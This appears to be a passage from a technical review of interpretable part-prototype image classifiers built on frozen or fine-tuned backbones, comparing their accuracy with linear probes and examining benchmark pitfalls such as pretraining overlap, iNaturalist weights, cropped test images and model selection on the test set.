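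A test that needs less computation freezes the fine-tuned backbone of a finished part-prototype classifier, discards the prototypes, and fits a linear probe to the same features. If the probe is as accurate as the prototype head, the classes were already easy to separate before the head compared the features with its prototypes. Fitting another probe to the backbone as it was before fine-tuning would show how much of that separation came from pretraining and how much from training with prototypes. The contribution from training with prototypes could be substantial, given how much the features changed when Moffett and colleagues swapped one similarity formula for another. Keeping the backbone frozen from the start avoids this complication, because the prototype head and the ordinary head then receive the same features.

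## Accuracy when the backbone stays frozen

Training the head does not change the features a frozen backbone produces, so it cannot separate two images that the backbone represents identically. This makes it possible to measure what the pretrained features contribute separately from what the head adds.

The baseline for accuracy is a linear probe on the same backbone. The comparison is valid only if the probe and the prototype head use the same features and the head has no layers of its own that could learn new ones. Most of the heads below fail at least one of these conditions.

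### ProtoFM: shared prototypes on DINOv2 features

*Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProtoFM, a head for networks pretrained on very large image collections. Its main version takes as input the patch vectors of DINOv2 ViT-B/14. This transformer divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each.

A small trained network, the *projector*, maps each patch vector $F_i$ to a new vector $Z_i$. ProtoFM then computes the cosine similarity between every $Z_i$ and each of 300 prototypes $p_n$, which all classes share:

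$$M_{n,i} = \cos(Z_i, p_n)$$

ProtoPNet would keep only the best match for each prototype. ProtoFM averages the $k$ best:

$$h_n = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} M_{n,i}$$

With $k = 2$ and similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the prototype scores 0.8. A single anomalous match therefore affects the score less than it would in ProtoPNet.

The score of class $d$ is a weighted sum in which no weight can be negative:

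$$\text{score}_d = \sum_n W_{d,n} \, h_n, \qquad W_{d,n} \ge 0$$

A prototype can lower a class score only if the average of its best matches is negative, meaning they point away from the prototype.

ProtoFM is trained on two versions of each image, with different geometry and colours. Its loss has four terms besides cross-entropy. One encourages ProtoFM to assign the same patch to the same prototype in both versions, and another encourages patches with similar DINOv2 features to share a prototype. The other two keep the prototypes distinct and remove weak links between prototypes and classes. In an ablation on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, the full model reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, and removing any one of the four terms gave between 94.6 and 96.2 per cent. The terms have little effect on accuracy, but they are meant to make the prototypes more consistent and the explanations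 shorter.

ProtoFM omits projection, so its prototypes are not copies of real patches. Turbé and colleagues instead illustrate each prototype with the training patches nearest to it. They justify this with research on how people represent a concept through several examples.

They report accuracy in per cent for all tasks except the chest X-rays, for which they report AUROC, also in per cent. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. The backbone for that task is RAD-DINO, a network specialised in chest X-rays.

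| Task | Backbone | ProtoFM | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 86.3 | 89.6 |
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| Cats and dogs (Oxford-IIIT Pets) | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| Pneumonia (AUROC) | RAD-DINO | 86.1 | 88.4 |
| Birds | CLIP ViT-L | 77.4 | – |
| Cars | CLIP ViT-L | 93.6 | – |

On birds, ProtoFM is 3.3 points less accurate than the linear probe on DINOv2, so it makes about a third more errors. It is still slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned prototype models in the same comparison, such as ST-ProtoPNet at 86.1 per cent and ProtoViT at 85.8. But those models use other backbones, and the linear probe beats all of them.

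The last two rows of the table show how much accuracy depends on the backbone. Replacing DINOv2 with CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, lowers accuracy on birds by 8.9 points and raises it on cars by 1.2. The table doesn't include a linear probe on CLIP, so it doesn't show how much of CLIP's information ProtoFM loses.

### Why ProtoFM seems to beat the probe on cars

A lead of 4.2 points over the probe on cars is surprising for a head that can only reuse existing features. Turbé and colleagues point it out but don't explain it. ProtoFM does have the advantage of more trained parameters, about 1.3 million compared with about 150,000 for a linear layer from 768 numbers to 196 car models. Fewer than 60,000 of ProtoFM's parameters are in its final layer, so most of the others are probably in the projector and in a small network used only for the training loss. The projector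 can also rearrange the features before they reach the prototypes.

ProtoFM also pools differently. Two car models from the same manufacturer may differ only in a grille or headlight that covers a few patches. Averaging over the whole image dilutes such a detail, while averaging over the best-matching patches preserves it.

The simplest explanation, though, is that the baseline was weak. The baseline figure of 88.2 per cent comes from the original DINOv2 publication. Pardyl and colleagues later trained their own linear probe on the CLS token of DINOv2 ViT-B/14 and got 93.2 per cent on cars and 90.4 on birds. Their backbone has register tokens, as ProtoFM's does, so it is the closer match. ProtoFM trails these figures by 0.8 points on cars and 4.1 on birds.

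The five-point difference between the two probes on cars could come from the registers, the training images or the optimiser. A probe trained with ProtoFM's own image sizes and augmentation would settle the question. Until someone trains one, the cars result is poor evidence that prototypes extract information a linear layer cannot.

### ProtoQuant and InfoDisent on ImageNet

ProtoQuant, the model of Janusz and colleagues, compares its prototypes directly with the backbone's feature vectors, without a projector. The prototypes are the entries of a *codebook*, a list of vectors that all classes share. As a rule of thumb, the codebook has about ten entries per class.

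Training has two stages. The codebook comes first, without any use of labels. Each feature vector $z_u$ finds the code with the highest cosine similarity, and gradient descent pulls that code towards it by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_u \lVert z_u - c_{q(u)} \rVert^2, \qquad q(u) = \arg\max_m \cos(z_u, c_m)$$

where $N$ is the number of feature vectors. The squared distance is smallest when a code sits at the average of the vectors assigned to it, so a code summarises many patches. A ProtoPNet prototype, by contrast, is an exact copy of one patch after projection. Janusz and colleagues call their codes grounded in the training data, but this is a looser kind of grounding than ProtoPNet's.

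The second stage replaces the ordinary head. At each position the codes compete through a softmax:

$$p_{m,u} = \frac{\exp(\cos(z_u, c_m)/\alpha)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(\cos(z_u, c_{m'})/\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The paper's formula multiplies by $\alpha$, but according to its appendix, smaller values make the competition sharper, which requires division. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives a code with a cosine of 0.9 about 7.4 times the share of a code with 0.7, whereas multiplying would give it only 1.02 times the share.

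The score of a code is its largest share anywhere in the image, and the class score is again a sum with non-negative weights:

$$s_m = \max_u \, p_{m,u}, \qquad \text{score}_k = \sum_m W_{k,m} \, s_m$$

Because of the softmax, a code's score depends on how similar the patch is to the other codes as well as to that code. Adding a near-duplicate of the code to the codebook would lower its score for the same patch.

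Earlier part-prototype models mostly used small datasets. Janusz and colleagues tested both ProtoQuant and InfoDisent on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. InfoDisent, which some of the same researchers developed slightly earlier, is also a head for frozen backbones. It tries to disentangle the information in the backbone's features, and the vectors it learns need not correspond to any real training patch.

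| Backbone | Ordinary head | ProtoQuant | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85 | 77.86 | 67.80 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14 | 82.87 | 82.80 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70 | 80.13 | 79.20 |

ProtoQuant loses 3.0 points on ResNet-50, 1.3 on ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 on the transformer. Its lead over InfoDisent is ten points on ResNet-50 but 0.07 on ConvNeXt-Large, which is well within the variation between runs.

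The figure for the transformer needs a correction because Janusz and colleagues fine-tuned the network before they froze it. The standard version classifies from the CLS token, which ProtoQuant discards, so they trained it to classify from the average of its patch tokens instead. Before this fine-tuning, the network scored 81.07 per cent, so the whole conversion lowers accuracy by 0.9 points.

All of these backbones were trained with an ordinary head on ImageNet's labels, to separate the same 1,000 classes that ProtoQuant has to recognise. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy a finished classifier loses when prototypes replace its head, which is around one point on modern backbones. It doesn't test whether prototypes could have learned the classes from features that hadn't been trained to separate them.

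### Whether the "frozen" bird backbones had seen bird labels

ProtoQuant also does well on fine-grained datasets. On birds, it trails the ordinary head by 2.0 points with ResNet-50 and 0.8 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, and matches it at 86.9 per cent with DeiT-Small. On cars, it trails by 0.8 points with ResNet-50 but leads by 0.2 with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 1.1 with DeiT-Small. A different table in the same paper gives 85.2 per cent for ProtoQuant with DeiT-Small on birds, which is reason for some scepticism about small gaps.

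The features of these backbones had been adapted to bird species, although Janusz and colleagues suggest otherwise by describing the backbones as pretrained on ImageNet and kept frozen.

ProtoQuant's original recipe first fine-tunes the backbone on the target dataset, according to Pardyl and colleagues, whose team includes three of the four people behind ProtoQuant. A codebook check by Janusz and colleagues is consistent with this. They replaced each feature vector with its nearest code and passed the result to what they call the "pretrained head". On CUB-200-2011 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, this head was right for 84.6 to 87.9 per cent of images, depending on the size of the codebook. A head from ImageNet has no outputs for the 200 species in that dataset, so this one must have been trained on them, though that alone doesn't show whether the backbone was trained too.

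ProtoQuant's backbone is frozen only while the codebook and prototype head train. Before that, it was trained on bird labels as an ordinary black-box classifier. PIP-Net and ProtoViT also adapt their backbones to birds, but their prototypes take part in that training. Comparisons often treat ProtoQuant as frozen and the other two as fine-tuned, which overlooks ProtoQuant's earlier training on birds.

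If both heads use the same fine-tuned network, as the design implies, differences in their accuracy don't come from backbones trained under different losses. But starting from that network also limits the claim, because it had already learned to separate the species, without constraints, before any codes existed.

With 4,000 codes, the pretrained head scores 87.4 per cent on the quantised features and ProtoQuant's head scores 87.7, so the new head adds about a quarter of a point. The pretrained head learned from the original features and was never trained on codes. That it still works so well means the codes preserve the distinctions that fine-tuning created.

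Freezing the backbone also saves less computation than it appears to. An epoch takes 11.5 seconds with the backbone frozen and 22.0 seconds when the whole network is trained, but these figures leave out the initial fine-tuning, which is necessary unless a suitable bird classifier already exists.

### Prototype heads on features without bird labels

Pardyl and colleagues adapted ProtoQuant and PIP-Net to a frozen DINOv2 backbone, so training on class labels could change the prototypes but not the features. They evaluated the result by training an unconstrained linear layer on the prototype scores. The figures are percentages.

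| Input to the linear layer | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token of DINOv2 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 88.6 | 99.7 |
| PIP-Net's prototype scores | 88.9 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 99.6 |
| ProtoQuant's prototype scores | 84.9 | 91.3 | 86.0 | 99.6 |

The linear layer may use negative weights, which neither model's own head allows. The table therefore shows how much class information the prototype scores retain, and the interpretable heads could be less accurate. Classifying flowers with these features is too easy to reveal differences between the methods.

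On birds, ProtoQuant scores 5.5 points below the CLS token. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny trained on bird labels, it was only 0.8 points below the ordinary head. The gap may be smaller there because training on species labels makes patches of the same species resemble each other, so the nearest code already indicates the species. In a general-purpose network, patches may group more by body part, and one code for "wing" can cover wings of many species. This explanation is a guess, because the backbones and final layers also differ between the two experiments.

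PIP-Net does much better, scoring 1.5 points below the CLS token and 4.6 points above the 84.3 per cent it reached with a fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny. Even allowing for the more flexible final layer, using a better frozen backbone seems to have helped PIP-Net more than fine-tuning a weaker one.

Part of the remaining deficit may come from the input rather than the prototypes. Both heads use patch vectors, but the reference uses the CLS token, which DINOv2 trains as a summary of the image. On PartImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs from 158 classes with outlines of object parts, Pardyl and colleagues report that a linear layer scores 89.3 per cent on the CLS token but only 85.7 on the average of the patch vectors. ProtoQuant scores up to 87.8 and PIP-Net up to 87.5.

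The two models score nearly two points below one linear probe and about two points above the other. The gain suggests that choosing the best match for each prototype preserves local details that averaging loses. ProtoFM also reads only patch vectors, so the missing CLS token may explain part of its deficit on birds too.

### New layers in front of the prototypes

If general-purpose features are not quite good enough, a designer can keep the backbone frozen and put trained layers between it and the prototypes. ProtoFM does this on a modest scale with a projector, and DINO-QPM does so with a small network.

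*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such layers can matter. For each class, the method takes the DINOv2 vectors of all patches that show the object rather than the background, and sorts them into a few clusters (three or five in the experiments). The sorting maximises the similarity between patches and their cluster's prototype while keeping the clusters about equal in size. Each prototype is a running average of the patch vectors in its cluster, not a parameter that gradient descent adjusts.

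To classify an image, the model finds the best match for each prototype and takes a weighted average over the $K$ prototypes of each class $c$:

$$\text{score}_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{c,k} \, \max_u \cos(z_u, p_{c,k})$$

With frozen DINOv2 features, this procedure reaches 77.96 per cent accuracy on birds, which is high given that it uses labels only to decide which patches belong to which species. Accuracy falls to 9.25 per cent if the clusters can be any size.

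Zhu and colleagues then add a transformer block at the end of the backbone. The block begins as a copy of the one before it, with some weights set to zero so that at first it passes its input through unchanged. They keep the original backbone and the prototypes fixed and train the new block and the weights $w_{c,k}$ for five epochs. Accuracy rises to 91.02 per cent.

The original weights are still frozen, but the added block produces new vectors to compare with the prototypes. A block of this size has about 7 million parameters, over five times as many as all the trained parts of ProtoFM. It can learn to separate the species as a fine-tuned backbone does, and it is no easier to interpret. The 78 per cent figure is the frozen-backbone result, and most of the thirteen-point gain probably comes from features that the added block learned from bird labels.

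Zhu and colleagues also trained five earlier prototype models on three self-supervised backbones, two sizes of DINOv2 and one of the older DINO. The figures below are for birds, with five prototypes per class, and cover DINO and the DINOv2 backbone closest to it in size.

| Model | DINO ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 78.9 | 88.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 81.7 | 88.1 |
| ProtoPool | 78.2 | 89.9 |
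| TesNet | 82.3 | 90.4 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 84.5 | 90.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 86.9 | 90.8 |

EvalProtoPNet is a variant of TesNet with extra modules meant to make its explanations more consistent. The best and worst heads differ in accuracy by 8.8 points on DINO but only 2.7 on DINOv2, where even the worst head beats the best head on DINO. A strong backbone makes the choice of head matter less, so high accuracy on a strong backbone reveals little about the head.

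### DisParQ: discrete concepts and a transformer decoder

DisParQ, the method of Pardyl and colleagues, instead puts its trained layers between the concepts and the label. It doesn't score classes from prototype similarities, so it is related to part-prototype classifiers but isn't one. It is designed to describe an image entirely in discrete terms and then recover the backbone's summary of the image from that description.

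The method starts from the patch vectors of a frozen DINOv2. A small attention module combines the vectors from the last four layers, and a second pretrained network enlarges the grid from 16 by 16 to 32 by 32 positions. DisParQ compares each vector $z_u$ with 1,024 prototypes $w_n$, here called concepts, and averages the result over the image:

$$A_{n,u} = \text{softmax}_n\left(-\lVert z_u - w_n \rVert^2\right), \qquad \chi_n = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_u A_{n,u}$$

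It keeps the 16 concepts with the highest scores $\chi_n$, after an adjustment that stops a few concepts from dominating the whole dataset. It then maps each position to the one concept among these 16 that fits it best.

A map of concepts records that there is a wheel in a certain place, but not what kind of wheel. DisParQ therefore adds an *attribute* to each concept in the image. It averages the vectors in the concept's region to get $\bar{z}_n$, scales this average and the prototype to length 1, and takes the difference:

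$$r_n = \frac{\bar{z}_n}{\lVert \bar{z}_n \rVert} - \frac{w_n}{\lVert w_n \rVert}$$

A trained layer transforms this difference into a vector of 768 numbers and cuts the vector into 16 pieces. Each piece is replaced by the nearest of 64 stored vectors, so the attribute becomes a list of 16 whole numbers.

Finally, a *decoder*, a transformer with three blocks, turns the description back into a single vector. Its input at each position is the sum of a concept vector, an attribute vector and a position vector. It is trained to match the CLS token that DINOv2 computes for the same image, using a loss that measures the angle between the two vectors. Labels are first used when a linear probe is trained on the decoder's output.

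On ImageNet this probe scores 83.2 per cent, compared with 83.4 for the same kind of probe on DINOv2. The gap is 0.1 points on Places365 (a large set of scenes), 1.0 on birds, 2.2 on cars and 0.8 on dogs. Pardyl and colleagues also tried other pretrained networks, and in six of the seven configurations overall, DisParQ scored within 2 points of a probe on the backbone.

A method that learns to imitate the backbone's output should reach accuracy close to the backbone's. This accuracy shows that the discrete description preserves nearly all the information the probe needs, but it doesn't show that a person could work out the label from the description.

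One obstacle is that each concept can have $2^{96}$ different attributes, from sixteen choices among 64 options, which is far too many for anyone to learn what each means. But removing the attributes in an ablation on PartImageNet lowered accuracy by 12.2 points, from 89.0 per cent to about 76.7. Using a simpler attribute instead, with one choice among 64 options for the whole concept, lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. A person could look through 64 variants of a wheel, so this version may be the better compromise.

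The other obstacle is the decoder, which has about 23 million parameters. Its attention layers let every position influence every other, so a concept's contribution depends on which other concepts are present. ProtoPNet's class score is the sum of its prototypes' contributions, but in DisParQ the researchers have to delete a concept from the description, run the decoder again and measure how far the class score drops. The four largest drops account for 56 to 100 per cent of the sum of all positive drops. This method tests the model's behaviour from outside, as people also do with black-box networks, although here it works with parts rather than pixels.

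The decoder may not need to be so complex. Pardyl and colleagues tested a version on PartImageNet without transformer blocks, which averages the position vectors, then applies a normalisation and a linear layer. With the attributes still continuous, it scored 1.3 points below the full decoder's 89.5 per cent. In such a model, the concepts' contributions would add up, apart from one scaling factor for the whole image, much as they do in ProtoPNet. On this dataset, the transformer blocks add little accuracy but make it much harder to trace how the concepts determine the label.

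## Pretraining overlap and the choice of benchmarks

A linear layer on frozen DINOv2 features already correctly classifies about nine in ten of the birds in CUB-200-2011. Some of that accuracy could come from pretraining data that overlaps with the benchmark. A pretraining collection may contain the test photographs, other photographs labelled with the same species, or unlabelled pictures selected because they resemble the benchmark. Only copies of test photographs break the usual rules of testing, but the available figures suggest that species labels raise bird scores more than those copies do.

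### Where the benchmark photographs come from

CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Ma and colleagues give the standard split as 5,994 training and 5,794 test images. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) annotate each photograph in *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)* with a bounding box around the bird, 15 part locations and 312 yes-or-no attributes. They warn on their download page that some of the images are also in ImageNet, so "the test set of CUB may overlap with the training set" of a pretrained network. Their warning covers any network pretrained on Flickr pictures, but they don't give the number of shared images.

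The 196 classes of Stanford Cars are narrow. A typical one is "Bentley Continental GT Coupe 2007".

Stanford Dogs has the closest tie to ImageNet. *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization* describes how Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues downloaded all the dataset's images from ImageNet, chose 120 breeds, and discarded small or distorted pictures, leaving 20,580. Each breed has 100 training images, 12,000 in total, and the other 8,580 are for testing. Khosla and colleagues removed duplicates within the dataset, but this doesn't remove its overlap with ImageNet. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet may therefore have trained on the test photographs with their breed labels.

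### How much duplicate photographs can add

Suppose a fraction $d$ of the test images also appears in the pretraining data. If a model is right on a share $m$ of those copies and a share $c$ of the clean images, its reported accuracy is

$$a = (1-d)\,c + d\,m$$

so the copies inflate it by $a - c = d\,(m - c)$. Since $m$ cannot exceed 100 per cent, the inflation cannot exceed $d\,(100 - c)$ points.

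*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) gives figures for every term in the formula. In CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, its detector matched 229 of the 10,000 test images to images in the ImageNet training set. Accuracy was 95.6 per cent on these copies and 87.5 per cent on the rest. By the formula, the copies inflated accuracy by 0.0229 × 8.1, or about 0.2 points, which is consistent with the 87.7 per cent on the full test set. On the easier CIFAR-10, the copies added 0.02 points.

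Larger pretraining collections contain more copies of test images. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) reports that 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 11 per cent, have near-duplicates in JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images. Removing those validation images from the test barely changed the results. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports almost no change from a similar check on several smaller benchmarks.

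*Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification* (2019) gives the most useful count for birds. The researchers compared CUB with YFCC-100M, a collection of about 100 million photographs. They ranked pairs of images by the distance between their feature vectors, reviewed the closest pairs by hand, and removed 218 photographs from the pretraining data. If each matched a different test image, $d$ would be 3.8 per cent. For a model that is right on 85 per cent of clean images, the copies could raise accuracy by at most 0.038 × 15, or about 0.6 points. YFCC-100M is not ImageNet, so this is only a guide to the size of the problem for an ImageNet backbone.

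This reassurance does not extend to Stanford Dogs. If nearly every test image is also a pretraining image, $d$ is close to 1, and a model that recognises 80 per cent of unfamiliar dogs could in principle score almost 100 per cent.

### Pictures selected to resemble a benchmark

Removing copies of benchmark images from the pretraining data does not remove every advantage. *DINOv2* (2023) built its curated pretraining collection by retrieving web images that resemble existing datasets. For small datasets, it took images from clusters of similar ones, up to a million per dataset.

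A benchmark on the list of retrieval targets can therefore shape the backbone even if no test photograph is in the pretraining data. With CUB as a target, for example, the network would train on many pictures with similar subjects and framing. They would have no species labels, but the resulting features would still suit CUB better than those of a network pretrained on random web images. Papers that report accuracy on frozen DINOv2 features should state whether their benchmark was a target, because this affects how well the accuracy would carry over to an unusual dataset, such as one of beetles or machine parts.

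### Backbones pretrained on species labels

iNaturalist is a more direct source of help. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, introduced ProtoTree, the prototype model with a decision tree. For cars, they started from a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights. For birds, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained for 180 epochs on iNaturalist2017, because its photographs of plants and animals made it "a suitable source domain".

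A network trained on iNaturalist has to separate species that differ in small markings, and its labels probably include many of the 200 species in CUB. A ProtoTree that starts from these weights already has features that capture much of what distinguishes one sparrow from another, so it has less to learn from CUB's 30 photographs per species.

This is a sensible way to build a bird classifier, but it spoils comparisons with models that start from ImageNet. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert compare ProtoTree's 82.2 per cent accuracy on birds with 79.2 per cent for a ProtoPNet on ResNet-34 with ImageNet weights. On cars, where both models used ImageNet weights, ProtoTree led by only 0.5 points. They report no bird result for ProtoTree with ImageNet weights, so the paper doesn't show how much of the three-point lead comes from the tree.

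The ProtoPool results are better evidence. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPool on several backbones in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, and used iNaturalist weights only for ResNet-50 on birds, to match ProtoTree. The table gives accuracy in per cent. All the car results use ImageNet weights.

| Backbone | Weights for birds | ProtoPool, birds | TesNet, birds | ProtoPool, cars |
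|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 80.3 | 82.7 | 89.3 |
| ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 85.5 | – | 88.9 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 81.5 | 82.8 | – |

ResNet-50 does slightly worse than the smaller ResNet-34 on cars, but on birds it beats ResNet-34 by 5.2 points and the much deeper ResNet-152 by 4.0. The architecture is the same in both tasks, so the gain on birds almost certainly comes from the iNaturalist weights. The paper does not include the direct test, which would be to run ProtoPool on birds using ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights. Such a run would plausibly score between 80 and 82 per cent.

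Rymarczyk and colleagues write that ProtoPool achieves the highest accuracy on birds, even against models with many more prototypes, but this is true only with the iNaturalist backbone. When ProtoPool and TesNet both use ImageNet weights, TesNet is more accurate by 2.4 points on ResNet-34 and 1.3 points on ResNet-152.

### Whether ProtoPool beats an ordinary ResNet-50

Papers often repeat figures like these from earlier work without saying how the models were pretrained. In a 2026 table, Janusz and colleagues list an ordinary ResNet-50 at 84.5 per cent on birds and ProtoPool, in the same group, at 85.5. A reader would conclude that the prototype model is one percentage point more accurate than its black-box counterpart.

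The 85.5 figure is the ProtoPool result with iNaturalist weights. Janusz and colleagues say the backbones in their own accuracy experiments were pretrained on ImageNet. The two models share an architecture but start from different weights, so the black box is not a true counterpart.

If both models started from ImageNet weights, ProtoPool's lead would probably disappear. Its results on ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 are 4.2 and 3.0 points below 84.5, so a ResNet-50 version would likely trail by three or four points. Some of that gap would come from the training recipe, because Janusz and colleagues use newer image augmentation than Rymarczyk and colleagues did. If both models started from iNaturalist weights, either could be more accurate. An ordinary ResNet-50 would need to gain only one point from the better weights to match ProtoPool, which seems to have gained at least four.

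The same row is also misleading on cars. The ProtoPool paper confirms that the 91.6 per cent came from an ensemble of five models. A single ProtoPool model on ResNet-50 scores 88.9 per cent, just below the ordinary network's 89.0.

### Cropped birds

Researchers can use the bounding boxes in CUB to crop each image before giving it to the model, which removes most of the distracting background and enlarges the bird. If the box covers a quarter of the photograph, it takes up about 12 of the 49 positions in a 7 by 7 feature grid before cropping, and all 49 after cropping and resizing.

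Ma and colleagues cropped the photographs to the birds, as Chen and colleagues had done. On VGG-16, ProtoPNet's accuracy falls from 76.1 per cent on Chen and colleagues' crops to 70.3 on the full photographs that Willard and colleagues used, and the ordinary network's falls from 74.6 to 70.9. Cropping seems to add nearly six points to ProtoPNet's accuracy and nearly four to the ordinary network's, turning ProtoPNet's deficit of 0.6 points into a lead of 1.5. The exact amounts are uncertain because the figures come from different papers with different training, but the gap between the two models can evidently change as well as their absolute accuracy.

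ProtoTree falls between the two practices, since Nauta, van Bree and Seifert used the boxes to make four extra crops of each training image but left the test images whole. Rymarczyk and colleagues prepared ProtoPool's data as ProtoPNet's designers did, which implies that they cropped the test images too. ProtoPool's 3.3-point lead over ProtoTree, on the same iNaturalist backbone, may therefore be partly due to easier test images. ProtoPool's comparison with the ordinary ResNet-50 may have the same flaw, since Janusz and colleagues describe a standard pipeline of random crops and don't mention the annotated boxes.

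A deployed classifier has a bounding box only if a person draws one or another network predicts it. Accuracy on crops made from annotated boxes therefore does not account for errors in locating the object.

### Choosing models on the test set

CUB's standard split has no validation set, so researchers who want one have to hold back some training images. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* uses a validation set rather than the test set to judge models during training, and lists this among its corrections to ProtoPNet and its derivatives.

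Judging on the test set inflates accuracy because the best score among several is partly luck. For a model with a true accuracy of 85 per cent, the standard error on 5,794 test images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{5794}} \approx 0.0047$$

or about half a point. If ten equally good models made independent errors, the best of them would on average look 0.7 points better than it is. Successive checkpoints of one training run make many of the same errors, so choosing among them gains less. Choosing among many runs with different settings can gain more. In Willard and colleagues' search, picking the run with the best test score instead of the best validation score raised the tuned ProtoPNet on DenseNet-121 by about two points.

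Willard and colleagues held back a tenth of the training images for validation, which left about 27 photographs per species instead of 30. A paper that does this reports lower accuracy than one that trains on all the images and selects on the test set, and the difference is not due to the models.

### Ensembles

An ensemble adds or averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Their errors partly cancel, so accuracy usually rises.

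| Model | Dataset | One model | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | Birds | 82.2 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| ProtoTree | Cars | 86.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| ProtoPool | Birds | 85.5 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| ProtoPool | Cars | 88.9 | 91.1 | 91.6 |

Combining five ProtoTrees raises accuracy by about five percentage points over a single tree, more than most new prototype designs gain over their predecessors. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert conclude that the ensemble approximates the accuracy of uninterpretable models, which they list at 85.8 and 87.5 per cent on birds. A fair test of how much accuracy prototypes lose would also combine five ordinary networks, which would probably improve their accuracy too. The ensemble's explanations are also longer, because one tree needs at most nine comparisons for a bird and five trees need up to 45.

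### What overlap does to a paired comparison

If a prototype model and its black-box counterpart start from the same weights, duplicates in the pretraining data help both. Writing $P$ for the prototype model and $B$ for the black box, the reported gap is

$$a_P - a_B = (1-d)(c_P - c_B) + d\,(m_P - m_B)$$

When both models do equally well on the copied images, the second term is zero and the true gap is multiplied by $1-d$. A true loss of 4 points would appear as 3.85 with 3.8 per cent copies, and as 0.4 with 90 per cent. This overlap cannot create a lead for the prototype model, but on a dataset like Stanford Dogs it could make a large loss of accuracy from the prototype head look negligible.

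The two models may also benefit unequally. A head that leaves the backbone frozen keeps whatever the backbone memorised, while a method that retrains the backbone may overwrite it. Janusz and colleagues report results on dogs and on Oxford Flowers that allow a rough check. *Big Transfer (BiT)* reports no duplicates between the ImageNet training set and the Flowers test set, so Flowers serves as a clean comparison. The table gives each prototype model's accuracy minus that of the ordinary network, in points. (LucidPPN is a prototype model that processes colour separately from shape and texture.)

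| Model and backbone | Birds | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ResNet-50 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +2.6 |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-Tiny | −4.1 | −11.2 | −5.3 |
| LucidPPN, ConvNeXt-Tiny | −6.9 | −12.6 | −2.1 |
| ProtoPFormer, DeiT-Small | −2.0 | +0.2 | – |

ProtoQuant stays within 1.5 points of the ordinary network on both dogs and flowers, except with ResNet-50, where it leads by more, and PIP-Net loses about as much accuracy on flowers as on birds. If overlap mainly hid the accuracy lost by using prototypes, the gaps would instead be smallest on dogs and largest on flowers. These results are fair evidence that duplicates did not produce the near-parity on birds.

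PIP-Net and LucidPPN lose much accuracy on dogs. Retraining may overwrite photographs that the backbone memorised, although ProtoPFormer also retrains its backbone and loses no accuracy. Alternatively, the dog pictures may be harder to match part by part, since, as Khosla and colleagues point out, many contain people and the dogs vary widely in age, pose and colour. Testing the models on dog photographs taken after the pretraining collections were complete would separate the two explanations.

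Different pretraining for the two models is a more serious problem than duplicates, because a paired comparison cancels an advantage only when both models share it. ProtoPool's iNaturalist weights appear to add four or five points to its accuracy, while the 218 possible duplicates would add at most 0.6.

### Evidence from other datasets

A bigger or more specialised dataset does not automatically solve the problem. The backbones ProtoQuant uses for ImageNet had already been trained on ImageNet's labels. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* also reports that 890 of ImageNet's validation images, about 1.8 per cent, have near-duplicates in its training set, which is too few to matter much.

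Willard and colleagues repeated their bird experiments on Stanford Dogs and found that the tuned prototype models remained competitive. This is a useful check on their tuning method, but it does little to test the effect of pretraining overlap, because most of their backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, which is also the source of the Stanford Dogs images.

Medical images differ from ImageNet far more than photographs of birds and cars do. ProtoFM lost 2.3 points of AUROC on chest X-rays, which can't be compared directly with a loss in accuracy but suggests that near-parity is not confined to birds and cars. Its backbone for that task was specialized for chest X-rays, so the audit has to be repeated on a different pretraining collection to establish which hospitals supplied the images and whether they include any of the test patients.

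Computer-generated images, such as those in FunnyBirds, cannot appear in a pretraining set of photographs, but the FunnyBirds are simple enough that high accuracy on them is not very informative. A more demanding benchmark would use classes with fine distinctions and photographs taken after the backbone was pretrained, and it would compare the part-prototype classifier with a black-box counterpart trained on exactly the same images.

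### What an accuracy claim should state

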